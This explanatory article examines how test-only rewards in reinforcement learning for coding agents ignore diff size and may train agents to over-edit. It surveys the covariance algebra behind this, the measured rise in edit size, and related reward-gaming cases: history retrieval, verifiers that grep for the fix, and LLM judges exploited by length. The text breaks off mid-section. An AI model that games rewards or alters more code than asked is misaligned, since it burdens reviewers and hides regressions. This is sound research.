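# Test-only rewards and oversized code changes in reinforcement learning for coding agents

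## How do tests become a reward for coding agents, and what does that reward ignore?

A coding agent is a large language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It opens and edits files, runs terminal commands and reads their output until it submits a result. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For software tasks, the score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that call the project's code and check that it behaves correctly. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward of 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise as a standard way to train such agents.

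A test reward of this kind measures how the program behaves after the change. It does not depend on the diff, which is the set of lines that the change adds, deletes or alters, so a one-line diff and a sixty-line diff get the same reward if both pass. People who review and maintain the code do not treat the two as equal. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether training on test rewards makes agents rewrite more than they need to, and whether including diff size in the reward would help.

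### The training loop

Training starts from a repository, a project's folder of code and history, as it was just before somebody fixed a bug. *SWE-Master* (2026), an open-source training project, has a typical set-up. The repository is in a container, an isolated environment with the project's software installed, and the agent receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request). It has one tool for running shell commands, one for viewing and editing files, and one for submitting. At each step the model writes reasoning and a tool call, and the container returns the output, such as a file's contents or an error log. The attempt, or rollout, ends when the agent submits or runs out of steps, tokens or time. A grading program then extracts the agent's changes as a diff, applies it to a clean copy of the original repository and runs the tests on that copy.

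The grader checks only the final state of the code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that tests can show that a patch passes but not that the agent arrived at it by honest debugging. The agent may, for example, have retrieved the original fix. To prevent this, *SWE-Master* blocks the commands that display a repository's history.

Besides the tests, its reward depends only on whether the agent submits its work before reaching a limit. Early in training, about 20% of rollouts hit a limit first and scored zero, although 24.3% of these truncated attempts had resolved the issue. The developers changed the rule so that the grader tests whatever is in the repository at the cut-off and multiplies the result by 0.5. Trainers can therefore add terms to a test-only reward when it causes problems, as they did here, but this reward still ignores the size of the agent's diff.

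### Building tasks from merged pull requests

The tasks and their tests come mostly from GitHub, where developers propose changes to a project as pull requests and maintainers merge the ones they accept. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for turning pull requests into tasks. It collected about 90,000 of them from 12 Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue, and changed the project's test files. It then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

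The Qwen team's account of June 2026 describes an automated pipeline based on the same idea. The pipeline takes a merged pull request linked to an issue and splits it into a fix patch, with the source code changes, and a test patch, with the test changes. It restores the repository to its state before the fix, builds a container, and has a building agent write a verifier, a script that ends in either a pass or a fail. The verifier must fail with only the test patch applied, since the bug is still there, and pass with both patches applied. Otherwise, the building agent revises the script and tries again. *MEnvAgent* (2026), a separate project for building such environments, applies the same two-stage check.

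*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineering behind the Qwen pipeline. Repeated checking raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set of pull requests. The two conditions alone were too weak, because a script can satisfy both by searching the source files for the text of the expected fix without running any code. The pipeline therefore includes a detector that rejects such scripts while the building agent is still working. The group produced 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests.

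Early in this construction, Chen and colleagues removed pull requests that changed too many files or lines, because they considered such tasks overly complex or noisy. Each remaining task includes the human developers' fix, which researchers often call the gold patch and which shows how much the developers changed. In SWE-bench, gold patches average 32.8 changed lines across 1.7 files. A trainer could compare the size of an agent's diff with that of the gold patch with very little computation, but the standard reward uses the gold patch only to validate the verifier.

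A finished task has two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, so they check that the agent resolved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass afterwards, so they check that the agent broke nothing. Each SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more, while a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. The agent normally sees neither kind. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents a curated edition of the benchmark, the agent gets only the issue text and the codebase. Hiding the tests prevents the agent from writing code that merely returns the expected answers, though it can still run the project's visible tests or write its own.

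### From pass or fail to an update

Pass and fail are only scores, and the training algorithm has to turn them into changes to the model. Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to do. GRPO drops that second model. It samples a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

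Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how spread out they are. Training makes the steps of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt one bug and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Both passing rollouts get +1.73 even if one changed a single line and the other rewrote the whole function. The basic version of GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so in the rewritten function, the tokens for the one necessary line and those for the unnecessary lines all get +1.73.

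If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that task, even if the eight diffs range from two lines to two hundred. The same happens when all eight fail, which concerns Xu and colleagues because the model then learns nothing from hard tasks.

Training projects calculate the advantage differently. *SWE-Master* subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation, to avoid a bias linked to task difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, explains that such a bias arises because the standard deviation is small when nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, and dividing by it inflates the advantage. *FC-SWE* (2026), another training method for software agents, also subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts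 but does divide by the standard deviation. All of these formulas calculate the advantage from rewards alone, so they don't account for the diff or anything else the reward leaves out.

### What "scope-blind" means

The property has an exact definition. Write s for the state of the repository after the agent's change, and oₜ(s) for the outcome of test t on that state, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With m tests, the binary reward is their product:

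R(s) = o₁(s) × o₂(s) × … × oₘ(s)

If any test fails, the product is zero. Suppose two different changes lead to the states s and s′. If oₜ(s) = oₜ(s′) for every test, then R(s) = R(s′), regardless of how many lines each change alters, which files it touches or which new package dependencies it adds. A reward that ignores the extent of a change in this way is scope-blind. These features can still affect the reward if they alter a test outcome, as they may when an agent edits the tests or installs a package.

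Some rewards use a finer score than pass-or-fail but still depend only on test outcomes. One such score is the fraction of tests that pass, but Xu and colleagues found that training on it collapsed. They proposed a scheme that gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass and also scores intermediate versions of the code. This scheme improved on the binary reward, resolving 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, compared with 34.6%. Under either of these finer scores, two changes with identical test outcomes, including any intermediate ones, still receive the same reward.

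A broad change still carries some risk for the agent under a scope-blind reward. If a rewrite breaks something that a pass-to-pass test covers, the binary reward drops to zero, and an agent that touches more code has more opportunities to break something. In most tasks, tests of existing behaviour far outnumber tests for the requested fix. Xu and colleagues observe that under the pass-fraction reward, the penalty for a regression can therefore outweigh the gain from progress and discourage agents from changing anything. The tests protect only the behaviour they cover, so breaking a function that no test calls does not affect the score. Adding working code that nobody needed does not affect it either.

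### One bug, two repairs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give an example small enough to check by hand. It is a function from a benchmark of short Python functions into which they inserted small bugs. The bug here is an off-by-one error, a boundary set one position too high or too low. Correcting one line fixes it, and they confirmed that the one-line patch passes all five of the task's tests.

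Given the same function, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added sixty. The new code validates the inputs, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve. It passes the same five tests. Both repairs therefore get a reward of 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and they would receive the same advantage if they were in the same GRPO group.

Twenty models were each given the same input five times. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60. A short answer can therefore fix the bug, and a test reward would score the short and long answers the same. The example shows how such a reward would score GPT-5.4's answer, but not how the model acquired the habit of writing long ones. A developer with messy data might find the added check for missing values useful, but nobody had asked for it and no test required it.

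### Why developers train on tests all the same

The most obvious reason to use tests as the reward is scale. A single pass through the 807,693 tasks of *SWE-Universe*, at eight rollouts each, would produce about 6.5 million patches. No team of reviewers could read that many, but a cluster of machines can run the tests unattended. The results are also hard to dispute, because the verifier script either exits with zero or doesn't, and anyone who doubts the outcome can run it again.

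The alternatives to tests also have weaknesses. The Qwen team compares reward signals by whether they can be produced at scale, how much of the user's intent they reflect, and whether they stay reliable when a model trains against them. Tests are easy to produce at scale and fairly reliable, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Human experts judge intent well but cannot grade millions of attempts. A language model acting as judge can grade at that scale and take more of the intent into account, but the model in training learns to exploit it. When the Qwen team scored web pages with judges that looked only at source code and screenshots, the models in training learned to write longer and longer code because length raised the score. Replacing tests with a judge may therefore not fix oversized changes.

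There is also a case for deliberately ignoring the form of a solution. Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength of SWE-bench that a model may solve an issue differently from the original developers. A reward based on similarity to the gold patch would penalize a correct fix made in a different place or style. Tests let the agent find its own solution, but they also leave unnecessary code unpenalized.

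Tests can also be wrong for the task. Chen and colleagues found that some descriptions in their dataset were ambiguous and that some tests did not match the description. The Qwen team responded by using an automated judge to filter out such tasks. Training on the filtered set improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The filter checks whether the instructions are clear and the tests fit them, but it does not address the size of the agent's changes.

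### Why the size of a diff matters

Most professional programming is maintenance. A reviewer who receives a diff has to work out what changed, whether the change is safe and how it relates to the existing code, and each altered line adds to that work. Zhu and colleagues argue that an unnecessarily large diff makes review harder and can also hide regressions that the tests do not cover. A reward based only on tests does not penalize those regressions, which leaves the reviewer as the main safeguard against them. If the reviewer misses one, the software's users bear the consequences.

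In a test of whether developers prefer small diffs, three people with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing which model had written them. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed its tests. They were compared on excess edit distance, which is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the gold patch, with both measured from the same buggy code and scaled to its length. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. The agreement is strong, but the study was small and the annotators were acquaintances of the authors. The functions also average about ten lines, so the figure may not carry over to changes spread across many files.

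Some tasks, such as restructuring a module, need large changes. The largest gold patch in SWE-bench edits 5,888 lines. The problem is over-editing, where a change passes the tests but alters more code than the task requires. To detect over-editing, a trainer needs an estimate of how much change the task requires, which test results don't provide.

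## Why would a reward that ignores the size of a change make changes larger?

A test-only reward gives no credit for size, so it pushes towards larger edits only if they pass more often than small edits to the same task. Training then reinforces the larger edits more. If small and large edits pass equally often, training reinforces both equally and the average size stays the same.

### The condition for growth

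A simplified picture of training makes the condition exact. Suppose that for one task the model chooses from a fixed list of possible patches. Patch y has probability π(y), reward r(y) and size d(y) in changed lines, and E[·] is the average over patches, weighted by their probabilities. As training time t passes, each probability grows or shrinks in proportion to the patch's advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward:

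dπ(y)/dt = π(y) × (r(y) − E[r])

The expected diff size is E[d] = Σ π(y) d(y). Training changes the probabilities but not the sizes, so the expected size changes at the rate

dE[d]/dt = Σ d(y) π(y) (r(y) − E[r]) = E[d × r] − E[d] × E[r] = Cov(d, r)

This is the covariance of size and reward. It is positive when larger patches tend to earn more, negative when they tend to earn less, and zero when the two are uncorrelated.

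With only two kinds of patch, large and small, the covariance splits into three factors:

Cov(d, r) = p(1 − p) × (d_large − d_small) × (q_large − q_small)

Here p is the share of attempts that are large, and q is the pass rate for each kind of attempt, large or small. Edits therefore grow if the model makes both kinds and the large ones pass more often. Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, only differences in pass rate within a task matter. Agents may fail most often on bugs that need large changes, but that pattern across tasks doesn't push the model towards small edits.

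### A worked example

Suppose eight rollouts try to fix the same bug. Four make a local edit of 5 lines, and two of those rollouts pass. The other four rewrite 40 lines, and three of them pass. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, so before normalization each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.375 and each failing one has −0.625.

| | Local edits (5 lines) | Rewrites (40 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
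| Sum of advantages | 2 × 0.375 − 2 × 0.625 = −0.5 | 3 × 0.375 − 1 × 0.625 = +0.5 |

Training makes rewrites more likely and local edits less likely. The average of size times reward is (2 × 5 + 3 × 40) / 8 = 16.25. The average size is 22.5 lines and the average reward is 0.625, which multiply to about 14.06, so the covariance between size and reward is about +2.19. Basic GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which raises the covariance to about +4.5 but does not change its sign.

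A single update with a step of 0.1 raises the share of rewrites only from 50% to about 50.6%, and the expected size from 22.5 to 22.7 lines. But if the pass rates stay at 50% and 75%, repeated updates keep raising the share of rewrites until local edits have almost disappeared. Each update then has less effect, because few local edits remain to compare the rewrites with.

If three of the four rollouts of each kind pass, the mean reward is 0.75, so each pass has an advantage of +0.25 and each failure −0.75. The advantages sum to zero within each kind, so the covariance is also zero, even though the rewrites are eight times as long. The reward then pushes the model neither towards rewriting nor away from it. If rewrites pass more often early in training and local edits later catch up, the model keeps the habit of rewriting it has already acquired.

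### How far the idealization can be trusted

The derivation gives every patch its own adjustable probability. A real model writes patches token by token from shared parameters, so an update on one bug also changes its behaviour on others. The derivation also leaves out GRPO's limits on each update and the chance variation in a group of eight. Even when different kinds of edit have the same true pass rate, one kind will often have a higher pass rate within a single group, though these differences should average out over many groups.

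Researchers have applied the same algebra to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and some have compared the result with real training. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that entropy falls when more probable tokens have higher advantages, rises when they have lower ones, and stays the same when the covariance between probability and advantage is zero. But *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the underlying result holds for simple policies and that the term for transformers, the networks behind language models, is much more complex.

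Empirical support is weak. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the rank correlation between the covariance and the measured change in entropy was generally small during training. The suggested reason is that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) tracked the covariance over 50 training steps of a small model and found that a small fraction of tokens dominated it. The covariance of diff size and reward is therefore a reasonable guide to whether diffs will grow or shrink, but probably a poor guide to how fast.

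### Why larger edits might pass more often

The algebra does not show whether large edits pass more often. They might, because solving a task again can be easier than finding the bug. A local repair requires the model to identify the faulty line, but the model can write a replacement knowing only what the code should do, and language models have had a lot of practice writing functions from a description. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured an increase in edit size when models were trained on correctness alone. The paper's explanation, which is an interpretation rather than a measurement, is that the model makes large modifications to "hit" a correct solution and does not learn to fix errors precisely.

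*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It measures edit precision, roughly the share of a model's changed lines that were necessary for the repair. When models could revise a failed answer up to three times, their pass rates rose, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell. The paper concludes that the extra attempts succeed mainly by making the edit larger. This fits the re-solving explanation, but a model with several tries would pass more often even if the size of its edits made no difference.

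The re-solving explanation probably applies best to short, self-contained functions that come with a full description. An agent can't re-solve a whole repository, but it can rewrite the function where it suspects the bug.

A second possible reason is hedging. The agent can't see the tests that will grade it, so it may add input checks and fallbacks in case one of them matters. Suppose the local fix is right, but there is a probability h that a hidden test also requires behaviour the fix lacks. Extra code supplies that behaviour but has a probability b of breaking something else the tests cover. The local fix passes with probability 1 − h and the longer patch with probability 1 − b. Because the reward doesn't penalize added lines, the longer patch has the higher expected reward whenever h is greater than b, even if h is only 2% and b is 1%.

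Both patterns are common in large repairs. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 passing repairs from five models, all with high excess edit distance. Of these, 63.2% solved the task again instead of patching it locally, and 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks (a repair could do both). Because the sample included only passing repairs, it can't show whether such repairs pass more often than small ones. The added validation, checks and fallbacks were also unnecessary in this benchmark, because undoing the inserted bug was enough to pass. If they do help models pass, it must be on other tasks.

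### Tests that demand more than the task states

Hedging increases expected reward most when hidden tests check behavior missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, shows how common such mismatches can be. The benchmark draws its tasks from the history of software projects. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Investigator agents, with a human making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

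Two of the audit's four main categories could reward broader patches: overly strict tests, which enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify, and underspecified prompts, which omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Suppose an issue asks for a function to accept a list of names but doesn't say what should happen with a single name. If a hidden test calls the function with a single name, a patch has to handle both cases to pass. An agent that regularly covers several readings of the prompt would then pass more often and write more code.

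Extra code helps only when one patch can satisfy several readings of the task at once. If a strict test requires one exact error message, extra code doesn't help, because the function can return only one message. Low-coverage tests instead favour smaller patches, because they check too little of the requested feature and an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-based review did so in 4.1%.

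The audit covers a benchmark, and nobody has shown that training sets have the same share of broken tasks. OpenAI traces the problem to tests that developers wrote in a pull request to validate one specific change, rather than to define what every correct solution must do. Many training tasks also take their tests from pull requests, so the same cause applies to them. The audit makes it plausible that training rewards broader patches on some tasks, but it did not compare the pass rates of broad and narrow patches.

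### Evidence that small edits pass at least as often

In the closest measurement of how size and passing are related, however, smaller changes came with a higher average pass rate. Zhu and colleagues gave models the same buggy functions with two versions of the request, one of which also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. Across 50 pairs of model settings, the added clause reduced excess edit distance in every pair. The average pass rate rose from 81.49% to 83.74%, a gain of 2.26 points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.49 to 3.05, and it improved in 40 of the 50 settings.

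If large edits helped on these tasks, discouraging them should have lowered the pass rate. The added clause may have helped in other ways, for instance by indicating to the model that the existing code is mostly right. The tasks also suit small edits, since the functions are short and no reference repair changes more than two lines. The result might be different for a vague issue in a large repository.

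In training experiments, models did not need large edits to pass tests. Ke and colleagues found that a model trained with a mild edit penalty passed 91.19% of Python repair tasks on the first attempt, compared with 89.82% for one trained on correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues report 78.2% with an edit term in the reward and 73.5% without it.

These results do not contradict the covariance argument, because the reward's effect on change size depends on the edits a model makes at that point in training, not on the best edits it could learn to make. A model that is still bad at finding bugs may pass more often when it rewrites code, even if training could make its local repairs just as reliable. A direct test would compare the pass rates of a model's smaller and larger diffs on the same task at several points in training. The data already exists, since every rollout produces a diff and a test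 result.

### Length bias in GRPO

GRPO might also lengthen output through the way it averages over tokens. The original version divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. For example, two passing responses might each have an advantage of +1, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000. Each token then gets a weight of 0.001 in the shorter response and 0.00025 in the longer one, so training strengthens the shorter response more. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that this encourages correct answers to be brief but wrong answers to be longer, because a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training sets, which produce more failures, should therefore push towards longer responses.

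The measured effects are modest. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after an early phase of GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from about 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at about 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong responses from a small model trained with GRPO tended to be longer than correct ones, though hard problems alone could produce the same pattern.

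Dividing by response length may also have little overall effect. In the example where three local edits and three rewrites pass, the advantages of each kind sum to zero. If each kind has its own typical response length, they still sum to zero after the division. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that passing and failing samples roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias is "not very significant" there. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related method, where passing samples come to dominate the update and responses get shorter. Trainers can also remove the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

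Response length is also a poor measure of diff size. An agent's output includes its reasoning and tool calls, so a long response may contain only a one-line fix. When a model has to print a whole function, changing one line takes about as many tokens as rewriting every line. Length bias is well documented for text, but there is little evidence that it enlarges diffs.

### What works against large edits

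The risk that a change fails a pass-to-pass test can grow quickly with its size. Suppose each additional line has an independent 1% chance of breaking behaviour that a test covers. The 35 extra lines in the worked example then have about a 70% chance of breaking none of it. To match local edits that pass half the time, the model would have to get the repair itself right in about 71% of its rewrites. The 1% is only an illustration, but good pass-to-pass tests can cancel or even reverse the advantage of re-solving in this way.

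Models do break things in this way. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports a manual inspection of failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model fixed every original bug but introduced a new error that made the tests fail. Ke and colleagues show such a failure in a function that should round halves away from zero. The bug swapped the two rounding directions, and changing two lines would have fixed it. A model trained only on correctness rewrote the function, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and cannot handle an empty string.

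More thorough tests may catch more of these errors. The debugging benchmark's researchers took 216 patches that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with a larger set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected only four, but these had an average edit precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted patches. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that weak tests let some faulty rewrites through, which would make large edits look more successful during training than they are.

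Limits on turns and context could also discourage broad changes. An agent that edits many files needs more steps to write and check its work, and a rollout that runs out of steps may score zero, as it did at first in SWE-Master. But a limit can instead favour rewriting, because an agent can replace a function in a single tool call, while tracing a bug through several files may take dozens. The effect depends on whether editing and checking the code takes more steps than finding the bug.

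In one case from the astronomy library astropy, extra edits turned a pass into a failure. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, compared a coding agent working alone with one that also consulted two language models, a reviewer and a critic. The issue, astropy-14182, asked for a new `header_rows` argument in the code that writes tables as reStructuredText, a plain-text format. Working alone, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. When the agent worked with the other two models, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not object that this was out of scope. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

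Qiu and Gill count both changes as unrequested, but that is a matter of judgment, since a user who writes a table with extra header rows may well want to read it back. They also don't separate the effects of the two changes. If the two patches had been rollouts in one GRPO group, the covariance of size and reward would have been −2, and training would have favoured the shorter patch.

The shorter patch also passed in the other detailed case, from the plotting library matplotlib. It was about 20 lines long, while the patches that failed were 45 and 50 lines. The longer patches failed because they tried to restore settings after a reset had already erased them, whereas the short one stopped the reset from erasing them. A test reward would still have pushed the model towards shorter patches, even though length did not cause the failures.

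## Does training on test results alone make edits larger?

Training on test results alone made edits larger in the most direct experiment on this question. Ke and colleagues trained two small open models to repair short programs, with a reward that depended only on whether the repaired program was correct. After training, the models fixed more bugs, but a much smaller share of their fixes were as small as the reference repair. There is less evidence for agents that work in whole repositories, and most of it is indirect.

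### The training runs

The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which have about 3 and 7 billion parameters. Ke and colleagues trained each one separately on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, for a total of four runs.

The researchers made the training data by adding bugs to correct programs. For each of 2,869 Python problems from LeetCode, the model wrote 32 buggy versions of a correct solution. They kept four that differed as much as possible from one another and threw out any that still passed the tests, which left 10,242 examples. The same procedure gave 11,200 examples in Verilog. For each example, the model received the problem description and the buggy program and had to write out the whole corrected program. Each GRPO group had eight attempts.

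Ke and colleagues tested the models on 164 Python functions with bugs that people had inserted and 352 Verilog programs with bugs that language models had inserted. Each model made 20 attempts at every program.

### Edit cost and fix_p@k

The researchers measure the size of a repair by its edit cost:

edit cost = D(X, Y) / |X|

Here X is the buggy program, Y is the repaired one, and |X| is the number of lines in X. D(X, Y) is the smallest number of line insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns X into Y. If a repair changes two lines of a 20-line program, its edit cost is 0.1. Ke and colleagues strip comments and formatting first, so adding comments doesn't raise the edit cost.

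Their second measure, fix_p@k, combines size with correctness. An attempt counts only if it passes all the tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the gold patch. Suppose the gold patch changes two lines. A passing repair that changes three lines then counts under fix_1.5 and fix_2 but not under fix_1. The k is the number of attempts allowed. If c of the n attempts at a program qualify, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them qualifies is

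fix_p@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 1 this is simply c/n, the share of attempts that qualify. The familiar score pass@k uses the same formula but counts every attempt that passes the tests.

The strictest version, fix_1, compares only the amount of change, so a small repair passes even if it is in a different place from the gold patch. But a sensible repair that needs one more line than the gold patch fails, so fix_1 is a harsh test of any single repair and more useful for comparing the same model before and after training.

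### What changed after training

The last column of this table shows fix_1@1 divided by pass@1, which is the share of passing repairs that were precise, meaning no larger than the gold patch.

| Model and language | pass@1, before → after | fix_1@1, before → after | Precise share of passing repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Verilog | 57.36 → 68.37 | 36.70 → 8.49 | 64% → 12% |
| 7B, Python | 86.28 → 89.82 | 60.67 → 47.44 | 70% → 53% |
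| 3B, Verilog | 45.91 → 47.90 | 34.08 → 18.55 | 74% → 39% |
| 3B, Python | 53.78 → 80.52 | 33.72 → 34.27 | 63% → 43% |

The share is more informative than either score alone, because pass@1 ignores size and fix_1@1 combines how often the model passes with how small its passing repairs are. For the 3B model on Python, the share fell even though fix_1@1 barely moved, because nearly all of the net gain of 27 points in pass@1 came from repairs larger than the gold patch.

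The share of passing fixes that are precise can fall because the model starts solving hard bugs that it can only fix by rewriting, even if it repairs the easier bugs exactly as before. That can't explain three of the four runs, because the number of precise repairs also fell, and new successes would not reduce it. In the 7B Verilog run, it fell from about 37 to about 8 per 100 attempts.

It probably doesn't explain the 3B Python run, where the number of precise repairs stayed level. The model's chance of producing at least one precise repair in ten attempts fell from 60.93% to 41.66% after training, while its chance of at least one passing repair rose slightly, from 86.48% to 88.43%. So the model could sometimes repair certain bugs precisely before training but rarely or never did afterwards. Part of the drop is probably due to a loss of variety, since a model that makes ten similar attempts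 has fewer chances to find a small repair.

Ke and colleagues also found that edit cost rose during training as correctness improved, eventually passing 0.6, the equivalent of 12 line changes in a 20-line program. In separate runs that added an edit penalty but kept the same data and settings, fix_1@1 rose for both models in both languages, so reinforcement learning on these bugs doesn't have to make edits larger. The results fit the covariance argument but don't test it directly, because Ke and colleagues don't compare the pass rates of large and small repairs.

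Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on correctness alone and found that its repairs were larger than those of a model whose reward included an edit term. That comparison is between two rewards, not between one model before and after training. The before-and-after evidence therefore comes only from Ke and colleagues' four runs, and they report no spread across repeated training runs. The precise share fell sharply in all four, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

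### Does the result depend on counting lines?

Counting lines could exaggerate the change, because a line counts as changed even if only one variable name in it differs. Ke and colleagues therefore recalculated the Verilog results for the 7B model in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Fix_1@1 still fell, from 43.49 to 16.34.

The drop is much smaller under the looser standard of twice the gold patch. Measured in tokens, fix_2@1 fell from 49.69 to 38.42, so 56% of passing repairs still met that standard after training. Measured in lines, only 35% did. Some of the growth therefore probably came from small changes spread over extra lines, and not every repair that failed fix_1 was a wholesale rewrite.

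A speed test provides a further check that doesn't depend on the gold patch. It uses speculative decoding, a way to make a language model write faster. Here, the software guesses that the model will keep copying the buggy program and proposes the next several tokens, which the model then accepts or rejects together. The more of the original program a model keeps, the more guesses it accepts. After correctness-only training, the acceptance rate fell from 49.8% to 26.0% in Verilog and from 57.7% to 47.9% in Python. This drop also suggests larger edits, although the acceptance rate, unlike edit cost, falls when a model changes comments or layout. With fewer guesses accepted, the Verilog model wrote about 35% fewer tokens per second.

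### The habit carries over to another language

Ke and colleagues also trained a model on Python and tested it on Verilog. Its pass@1 fell from 57.12 to 48.81 and its fix_1@1 from 36.38 to 10.88. The share of its passing repairs that were precise therefore fell from about 64% to 22%, although it had received no reward for Verilog repairs.

A habit of rewriting that helps on the training tasks may therefore carry over to other tasks, including ones where it makes the model fail more often. A trainer who measures edit size only on the training tasks could miss this. The test covers one transfer between two very different languages, and the pass rate may have fallen for other reasons, such as the model losing some of its skill in Verilog.

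### How far this applies to coding agents

The experiment made rewriting unusually easy because the programs were short and fully described. The model also had to print the whole program each time, whereas an agent in a repository usually edits files with a tool and has to write more text to make a larger change. Ke and colleagues suggest that generating patches naturally favours small edits, but they leave the question to future work. This effect may be weak, since a test-only reward does not directly penalize the extra text.

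Submitting patches does not guarantee small ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared agents that used the same models in different ways. With Claude 3.5, agents that followed a fixed workflow changed 22 lines on average. OpenHands, an agent that chooses its own steps, changed 474 with the same model. The developers' own fixes averaged about 38. The models are old, and OpenHands added about four new files per patch, so its total includes much more than edits to existing code. Still, the comparison shows that the software around a model can change patch size more than twentyfold, so measuring the effect of training on patch size requires keeping that software fixed.

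Current coding agents also run on larger models, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A stronger model may find bugs well enough that it needs to rewrite less code. Results from the experiment's two models don't show a clear effect of size. After training, the larger model had a higher precise share than the smaller one in Python (53% against 43%) but a much lower one in Verilog (12% against 39%).

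Repository tasks also tend to have more tests of existing behaviour, which can make broad changes risky. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. On a repository task, the reward is the fraction of the requested checks that the agent satisfies, but it drops to zero if even one pass-to-pass test fails (a test that passed before the edit and should still pass). An agent that satisfies all 12 requested checks but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets no reward. This rule should discourage careless rewriting, but the reward still doesn't account for how much code the agent changes.

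### What repository-level training runs record

A limited search of arXiv found no repository-level training run that logs patch size, in lines or files, as training proceeds. The search did not cover laboratories' own websites, so such a log may exist.

The runs that the search did find track quantities other than edit size. *SWE-Master* plots reward, entropy and the number of turns the agent takes, and the number of turns gradually increased as the reward rose. Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model's median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 while its pass rate rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 new features for existing repositories. Neither trend shows whether the diffs grew, since the number of steps, like response length, is a poor guide to their size.

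Even if a record of changed lines showed the average diff growing during training, that would not necessarily mean over-editing, because finishing a feature usually takes more code. The untrained Kimi model often came close on DeepSWE, where its median failed run passed 86% of the target tests. In the cases that Mehta and colleagues examined, the trained model implemented requirements that the untrained one had left out.

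Comparing passing patches with the gold patch would help to separate the two. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) sets up such a comparison for 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved. For each task it calculates

ρ = log₁₀(size of the agent's patch / size of the gold patch)

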